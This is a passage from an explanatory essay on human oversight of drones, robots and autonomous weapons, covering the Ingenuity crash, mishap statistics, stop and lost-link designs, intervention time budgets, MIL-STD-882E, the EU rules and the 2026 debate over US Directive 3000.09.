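Nobody on Earth knew about the failure while it was happening, because the helicopter's software had about 12 seconds between losing track of the ground and landing, and a radio signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to reach Earth. The team saw pictures of the damage six days later. Perseverance's camera tracking has also failed on featureless ground, but the rover could stop. When Opportunity got stuck at Purgatory, its team had weeks to work it free. A helicopter that loses track of the ground still has to land, and it needs to know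 its sideways speed to land safely.

The last useful human decision was whether to fly at all. The team knew that the terrain was causing trouble. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The little helicopter that could’* cites project manager Teddy Tzanetos as saying that the team was testing the limits of the navigation system. In The Space Review's *The ongoing triumph of Ingenuity*, a team leader at AeroVironment, which helped build Ingenuity, recalls that most of the team preferred to keep pushing rather than stand down.

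That was a reasonable choice for an experimental machine that had already made 71 flights, when its engineers had planned at most five. Ingenuity was also among the ripples already and could leave only by flying. The same risk would be much harder to justify for a mission's only rover.

A better console or faster pilots could not have saved Ingenuity during the descent. Planners would have had to set limits beforehand, such as a minimum amount of visible texture at the landing site or a ban on routes across wide fields of ripples. They would also have needed training to notice when a machine is operating outside the conditions its designers assumed, especially after many successes. The investigators recommended navigation that works better over terrain with little texture, which would let planners relax these limits.

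### What mishap statistics count

Researchers look for patterns across accidents by sorting their causes into categories. Several studies of drones use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels. At Nogales, skipping the checklist would count as an unsafe act, and the confusing warning tone as a precondition for it. The missing instructor would count as a failure of supervision. CBP's decision to fly with almost no spare parts would be an organisational influence, although it may not have contributed to the crash.

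*A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) examined 88 Air Force mishaps from 2006 to 2011 that involved human error in operating MQ-1 Predators and MQ-9 Reapers. The two aircraft fly differently but used the same ground station. The original investigators had assigned the HFACS codes, and two specialists in aviation medicine and physiology recoded a sample to check them. Agreement was moderate to good, so some of the coding depended on who did it.

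The pattern of human errors differed significantly between the two aircraft in only one category, organisational climate. Taranto concluded that requirements for human performance should depend on the ground station rather than the aircraft. The Nogales accident supports paying attention to consoles, but Taranto's comparison is weak evidence that the station causes the errors, because every crew used the same one. Showing that it does would require comparing different stations with the same aircraft.

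*Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) used HFACS to look for repeated chains of error in 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from 1997 to 2005. *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) collected reports from nine investigating organisations on medium and large drones, and found that many mishaps involved poor decisions, which were associated with the technology operators were using and with their mental state. *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* (El Safany and Bromfield, 2025) studied British accident reports, most of them about drones under 10 kilograms.

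The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* and an Air Force study covered by FlightGlobal give other figures for the share of accidents that people cause. The share varies from source to source.

| Source | Accidents | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| FlightGlobal | 15 Predator mishaps, 1997–2003 | 12 mechanical |
| FlightGlobal | 15 costly Predator crashes, 2004–2006 | 12 human |
| U.S. Army | Army drones, 2019–2021 | Mostly equipment failures, with human error increasing |
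| Grindley and colleagues | 77 medium and large drones, 12 years to 2024 | Human factors involved in 42 |
| El Safany and Bromfield | 60 British losses of control, 2015–2021 | Design and manufacturing errors most common, at 34% |

When engines fail less often, human error makes up a larger share of crashes even if pilots make mistakes at the same rate as before, so the change in the Predator's record does not mean that its pilots got worse. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft's overall mishap rate had fallen from its peak.

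The coding system also affects which causes researchers find. El Safany and Bromfield criticise HFACS for covering only human causes and omitting failures of automation, manufacturing and communications. A researcher who uses it alone will find only human causes because it has no categories for others. Even with a broader system, researchers must decide how to classify accidents like Nogales, where a pilot skipped a step that a better console would not have required.

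In El Safany and Bromfield's sample, 62% of the accidents involved operators with less than 20 hours on that type of drone. Whether these operators had a higher accident rate depends on how much they flew. If they made 62% of all flights, their rate would be the same as everyone else's. The US Air Force recorded nine of its most serious unmanned aircraft mishaps in 2023 and three in 2025 up to 5 August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). Without flying hours, nobody can tell from these totals whether flying became safer.

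### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. Someone reading about Nogales already knows that the lever matters, but the pilot was dealing with a frozen console, a falling aircraft and a tone that could have had many meanings. Likewise, Flight 71 looks like a clear warning now, but Ingenuity's apparent survival of such a hard landing could also have reassured the team that the helicopter was tougher than expected.

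Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by reconstructing only what people could see at each moment. They can also give the same information to other trained operators, without revealing the outcome, and ask what they would do. If most of them would fire at the Tornado, replacing the crew would do little to prevent a similar accident. This test is imperfect because people who know they are being tested may be more suspicious than a crew at war.

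Investigators can also learn from cases in which the same mistake ended well. In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew switched operating positions on an Altair, an aircraft very similar to the Predator B, and accidentally cut off its fuel, but they restarted the engine. The NTSB mentions this in a footnote to its Nogales recommendations. The incident showed that a crew could recover from the mistake, but it was also an early sign that the design was dangerous, which an organisation that investigates only crashes would have missed.

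### The accidents that people prevented

Accident reports rarely include successful interventions, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether operators do more good than harm. Suppose a fault occurs on 1,000 flights and would destroy 500 aircraft if nobody intervened. Operators save 480 of these and lose the other 20, but they also crash ten aircraft that would have landed safely. Investigators then have 30 wrecks, and an operator made a mistake in every one. Someone who studied only those wrecks could conclude that operators were the problem, although without operators there would have been 500 crashes.

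If the fault would instead have destroyed only five aircraft without intervention, the same 30 wrecks would mean that operators had made things much worse. Investigators cannot tell from the wrecks alone which case occurred.

A log listed 16 console lockups since December 2005 involving the aircraft in the Nogales accident. In some of these, the pilot may have matched the levers correctly and kept flying, but the NTSB does not give a number. El Safany and Bromfield found that operators did not attempt recovery in 55% of the events studied. This does not establish how often an attempt would have worked, since many successful recoveries would never have led to an accident report.

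Prevented shootings are even harder to count, because the only record of one may be a personal account. The Register quotes one such account, in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst through a door and shouted "Don't shoot!" The Nogales drone's ground station, by contrast, recorded the aircraft's data and the status messages on its screens. An operator with similar equipment could search the records of routine flights and count every lockup and every switch between consoles, including the ones that went well.

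## Stop controls, lost links and the rules that require human oversight

If a technician has to burst through a door to prevent a shooting, the machine lacks a control it needs. Engineers try to equip machines with more dependable ways for people to intervene, and standards and laws require some of them. But a manufacturer can satisfy a badly written rule by seating someone at a screen who could never act in time. Rules are good evidence of what designers and armies have to do, but poor evidence of whether it works, since hardly anyone has compared accident rates before and after a rule took effect.

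### Building in a way to intervene

An emergency stop button bypasses the robot's ordinary software by breaking a circuit that the driving program cannot restore. The button stays down until someone releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. International machinery standards allow an emergency stop either to cut power to the motors at once or to brake under control and then cut the power. A loaded supply vehicle on a hill probably needs the controlled stop, because a sudden one could make it slide.

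An operator two kilometres away can't reach a stop button on the robot's hull, so many field robots also have a radio stop. In a common design, the transmitter sends a continuous "keep going" signal, and the robot stops when it no longer receives the signal. The robot therefore stops if the transmitter breaks, but anyone who can jam the frequency can also stop it.

A watchdog timer catches software that has frozen. The program has to reset the timer every fraction of a second, and if it doesn't, separate hardware stops the robot or restarts the computer. Engineers use the same idea to detect a lost link. The console sends a short message, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the robot treats the link as lost if no message arrives for long enough.

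The length of that silence is a compromise between needless stops and slow reactions. Suppose the console sends ten heartbeats a second and the radio loses one in ten at random. A robot that stops after three missing messages in a row will stop needlessly about every two minutes. If it waits for five, it will do so about every three hours, but it will drive for another 0.2 seconds before reacting to a real loss. Actual radio losses tend to come in bursts, so engineers have to measure them on site. A heartbeat shows only that the console is working, so it can continue while the operator is asleep. Similarly, a robot can keep resetting its watchdog on time while its map is badly wrong.

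Speed and area limits are interventions that people make in advance. The robot enforces them itself, so they work without a link, provided that it can determine its position. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second that can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If its position may be wrong by 5 metres and its brakes take half a second to respond, it has to begin braking 20 metres inside the boundary. Jamming of satellite navigation, as in Ukraine, can make the position error much larger, so an area limit also needs a rule for what the robot does when its position estimate becomes unreliable.

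Transferring control can leave nobody in charge, or two people giving conflicting orders. In a confirmed transfer, the new console loads the robot's current speed, mode and settings, and software checks that the physical controls match them. At Nogales, the controls did not match. The new operator then accepts control, the robot records the change, and the old console gives up control only after the robot has reported the change. Any of these messages can be lost, including the last, so the two consoles can never be certain that they agree. The robot's own record should therefore determine which console has control, and the robot should accept commands only from that console.

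When software hands control to a person, it should also confirm that the person is ready. An operator can press "accept" without understanding the situation. Asking them to mark which side of an obstacle is clear takes a few seconds longer, but it gives some evidence that they have looked. If the operator doesn't respond, the robot should go to a safe state by itself instead of handing over control.

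### When stopping is dangerous

Designers of most emergency controls assume that a stopped machine is safe. This is true of a rover on level ground because it needs no power to stay in place, although a solar-powered rover cannot wait indefinitely in the shade.

An aeroplane needs forward speed to stay in the air, so cutting its engine makes it descend rather than stop. Its lost-link behaviour has to be a flight plan, such as circling for ten minutes to see whether the link returns and then flying to a landing site. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs out. The plan also has to suit the aircraft's current position and condition. A route home that was safe at take-off may cross a storm two hours later, and an aircraft whose engine has failed cannot fly it.

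A robot on stairs can still slide or fall after its motors stop. If the stairs are treated as a 35-degree ramp, holding a stationary robot in place takes a coefficient of friction (a measure of grip) of at least tan 35°, or 0.70. Braking at 1 m/s² on the way down raises the requirement to about 0.82, compared with 0.10 for the same braking on level ground. Tracks can get extra hold by hooking over the edges of the steps, but a robot that stops with its weight too far back can still tip over. A humanoid halfway through a step may need its motors to stay upright. A sensible response is to finish the movement, reach a landing and then stop.

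Stopping can leave a military vehicle mechanically stable but exposed to fire. If it always stops when it loses its link, an enemy can choose where it stops by jamming the link there. It could instead continue to the next cover on its route, or reverse along ground it has just crossed. Both can endanger people who have moved onto the route, so the vehicle still has to brake for obstacles by itself.

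A weapon on the same vehicle needs a separate lost-link behaviour. The vehicle can keep moving, which protects it, while the gun locks so that it does not fire on people the operator can no longer see. Locking the gun puts troops at risk if the vehicle was defending them, but a designer with only one "lost link" setting cannot decide about the gun separately from the movement.

### The time budget

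An operator can prevent harm only if everything between the first sign of danger and the end of the response fits into the time available:

detection + understanding + decision + transmission + braking < time to harm

Suppose the supply vehicle comes round a bend and a person is lying 30 metres ahead. The operator needs one second to notice the shape, one second to identify it and half a second to decide what to do. Transmitting the picture and the stop command takes another half-second in total. These values are illustrative, and the vehicle brakes as in the earlier example.

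| | Watching, 36 km/h | Watching, 18 km/h | Busy with another robot, 18 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 s | 1 s | 10 s |
| Understanding | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Decision | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Transmission, both ways | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Braking | 2 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 5 s | 4 s | 13 s |
| Time to harm | 3 s | 6 s | 6 s |

At 36 kilometres an hour, the vehicle reaches the person just as the brakes come on. Halving the speed doubles the time it takes to reach the person and shortens the braking, so an attentive operator has two seconds to spare. An operator who is looking at another robot for ten seconds cannot stop the vehicle in time at either speed. On these figures, that operator could stop it in time only if it were travelling at about 8.6 kilometres an hour or less.

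The sum is slightly cautious because a braking vehicle covers less ground each second than one at full speed, but it isn't cautious about human response times. If the average total just fits, roughly half of the interventions will be late, so designers should use the slow responses of tired operators instead of the average. They should also measure operators' understanding of the situation separately from their button-pressing. A Patriot crew, for example, had about a minute but little independent information to help them understand what they saw.

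When the combined delays leave too little time to stop the robot, the designer can slow it down, detect the danger from further away or let the robot brake by itself. More training may shorten the operator's thinking time, but it can't shorten a radio delay or enable an operator to look at two screens at once. If none of these measures is enough, any useful human decision has to be made before the drive begins.

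### How much checking the software needs

MIL-STD-882E is the US military's system safety standard for military equipment in general. One part of it grades software by how much control the software has over a hazard and how bad the resulting accident could be. Engineers can often use past failures to estimate how likely a bolt is to break, but a software fault may appear whenever a particular situation occurs. The standard therefore uses the software's degree of control in place of a failure probability.

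It has five control categories. The examples below apply them to the supply vehicle.

1. **Autonomous:** The software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can detect a fault and intervene in time. An example is steering at high speed beside a column of soldiers.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** The software controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, such as a separate sensor that applies the brakes. This category also covers a display that requires the operator to act immediately to prevent an accident.
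3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** The software issues a command that something or someone else has to complete, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
4. **Influential:** The software supplies safety information, such as a map of soft ground, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting on it.
5. **No safety impact:** The software only counts kilometres.

The engineer combines the category with the severity of the accident to get a criticality index from 1, which requires the most checking, to 5. "Catastrophic" severity includes a death, "critical" includes a permanent partial disability, and "marginal" includes an injury that causes at least one lost working day. "Negligible" covers anything less.

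| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, then do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 does not require the code analysis, and index 3 does not require the code or design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. If developers skip the work required at index 1, the standard classes the remaining risk as high.

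In the table, a person who only watches makes little difference to the index. If the software could kill someone, moving from category 1 to category 2 leaves the index at 1. Requiring a person to complete the command can lower it to 2, but only if there are also independent safeguards. This seems right, because an operator who approves every recommendation on the screen isn't checking them independently.

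Category 2 depends on the operator having time to intervene, so an engineer who claims it should be able to produce a time budget. In the example at 36 kilometres an hour, even an alert operator does not count as a safety mechanism. MIL-STD-882E is therefore useful for identifying supervisors who could not intervene in time. But it governs how thoroughly developers check the software and does not guarantee the operator a working stop control. Code analysis also reveals less about an object detector that learned from examples, because its behaviour depends mostly on millions of learned numbers. Such software needs testing in mud, smoke and low sun, whatever its index.

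### European rules for machines and AI

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers work under the 2006 Machinery Directive, which requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time. The new Regulation adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which it defines as machinery that can maintain its essential safety functions without constant operator involvement.

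Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function for its autonomous mode. The supervisor must receive information remotely and be able to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. These actions must be possible only when the machine's protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the travel and working areas, directly or through a device. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and warn of present or impending danger that requires intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

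This requirement comes close to securing a usable chance to intervene, because it covers what the supervisor can see as well as the stop control. A console with a stop button but a frozen video feed would not comply. The Regulation does not require constant watching, though, so the chance to intervene depends heavily on how early the warning arrives. It also sets no general reaction time or limit on the number of machines per supervisor. A manufacturer would still need to use the time budget to show that one person could safely supervise ten machines.

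The requirement suits a quarry truck better than a robot in a cave. The Brisbane team's robots can explore beyond radio range and return with their data, but a supervisor cannot see their surroundings while they are out of range. The words "where relevant" may allow such machines. If not, under a strict reading the robots could not work in the places where rescuers most want to send them. The Regulation does not cover machinery specially designed for military or police purposes.

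Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". Cutting the power to a robot on stairs might not meet this requirement, because the robot could fall.

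Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is a reasonable aim, although participants in the experiments on diagnostic aids followed wrong advice even after opening the readings that contradicted it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles require more than a person's presence, but neither specifies how many seconds that person must have to respond.

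The Act classes only some robots that use AI as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the high-risk category covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, including machines that require an outside assessment, and AI intended for certain other listed uses. A rescue robot whose AI only sorts photographs might fall outside the category. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, so manufacturers would need to check the law in force before relying on the original dates.

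The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not on who owns it, so a robot that an army lends to a civilian rescue team can come within the Act's scope. On the battlefield, European states rely on the law of armed conflict and their own military rules.

### Who selects the target

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not cover unarmed vehicles, such as a robot carrying water. It categorizes weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how well the vehicle drives.

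| Category | Who selects the target | Operator's chance to intervene | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator chooses a target or a specific group | Before the attack | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, after activation | Can stop an attack before damage becomes unacceptable | Required, with exceptions for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, after activation | No further input required | Required, with an exception for some non-lethal uses |

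The vehicles at Fort Knox fit the semi-autonomous category if, as reported, an operator had to approve each attack. Software in this category may find, track and prioritise possible targets and decide when to fire, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. The counter-drone truck at Fort Bragg was semi-autonomous if its operator approved each shot, and probably operator-supervised if not. Even then, it might not need senior review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles against objects such as drones.

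A "specific target group" can be one particular formation of tanks, but not tanks in general. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a difficult case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may search for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the group. If they may, software makes much of the selection that a person is supposed to make in this category.

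US Defense Department policy requires weapons of every category to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. In 2021, an American colonel working on defences against drones said that department policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, calls him "simply wrong".

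The weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area that match the operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or obtain more input before continuing. If the link is jammed, the weapon cannot obtain that input and must end the attack. The controls must show the system's status, distinguish the person's actions from the machine's, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also requires system safety work under MIL-STD-882E.

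Operator-supervised weapons are meant to let operators stop an attack before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", which in effect sets a time limit without specifying its length. This gives operators a usable chance to intervene if testers measure whether ordinary crews can act within that limit, but not if they test only that the stop button works.

The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select and attack new targets when communications failed. The 2023 text has no such sentence. Its definitions partly cover this case, since a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode and would normally need senior review. But the old wording was a specific requirement that engineers could build to and testers could check,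 and it would be worth restoring.

Senior officials review the weapon twice, before formal development and before it enters service. Each time, three officials must confirm, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement and limits the consequences of failure. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but a separate legal review is still required. Congress has also legislated on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The review may improve a design considerably, but it happens long before an operator in the field has to decide whether a vehicle is an ambulance.

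### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of military AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to its use. It also requires systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

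That definition sets no deadline for the correction. An operator who stops a vehicle before it fires satisfies it, but an engineer who reads the log the next morning and changes the software might too. The memorandum is also meant to prevent any company from disabling AI that American forces depend on. This would protect operators from an unexpected cut-off by a supplier, but not from enemy jamming.

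Regular revision makes sense because the technology is changing so quickly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The short deadline was more controversial. Senator Gallego's office (2026) warned in a letter of 12 June that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians, and asked how the new text would prevent such attacks.

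By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own rules in a draft of the annual defence bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. The draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility".

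The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the draft's requirements for the weapons. Operators would have to be able to supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. They would also need adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These requirements come closer to giving operators a usable chance to stop an attack than the phrase about responsibility does, because an officer can be responsible for an attack that nobody could have stopped. However, the draft does not specify how much time an operator must have, and manual control is impossible once the link is lost.

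The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Accident investigators badly need such data. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work against a realistic, adapting enemy, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom. It instructs the department to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but is less specific, according to the Arms Control Association. Neither version had become law by early December 2026.

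No revised directive had publicly appeared by then either. The renamed Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 text in mid-August, before the deadline. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) described plans for a new command for unmanned forces in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, but didn't mention a new version of the directive. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it, but the 2023 version is the latest one available to the public.

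### Human judgement or human control

Many campaigners and some governments want international law to require "meaningful human control" instead. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase to the debate in about 2013. Supporters differ on the details, but generally want a person to understand the weapon and the situation, limit where and how long the weapon operates, and be able to intervene. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

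The argument for requiring "control" rather than "judgement" is that judgement can end too early. A commander might judge the situation carefully before launching a weapon that then searches for targets for six hours, during which a bus route reopens and a friendly patrol arrives. Requiring "appropriate" judgement also lets the armed forces decide how much judgement is enough for their own weapons. A requirement for "meaningful" control would give a lawyer or a reluctant operator firmer grounds to object, at least if "meaningful" had an agreed definition.

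In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, American officials defended the flexibility by explaining that the right level of judgement depends on the situation. A gun that defends a ship against a dozen incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire. Requiring an operator to approve every shot could get the crew killed, or lead the operator to press the button without looking. The commander can exercise more useful judgement beforehand, by deciding when to switch the gun on and which part of the sky it may fire into.

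Another risk is that "control" will come to mean only operating the controls. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had direct control over the launch, but too little information to judge the target well. Advocates of meaningful human control can fairly reply that they include the word "meaningful" for this reason. Just Security calls both phrases ambiguous, and disagreement over definitions has helped slow international talks. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026.

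In the case of the scattered tanks, the two approaches could lead to different weapons. Someone who emphasises judgement could argue that the commander made the important decision at launch, while a supporter of control would want an operator to look again, or the attack to lapse if the link was down. The directive's limits on time and area could achieve what the supporter of control wants without changing the phrase. If the commander's approval expired after ten minutes, drones arriving after 20 minutes would have to obtain a new decision or turn back, and a tester could check that they did.
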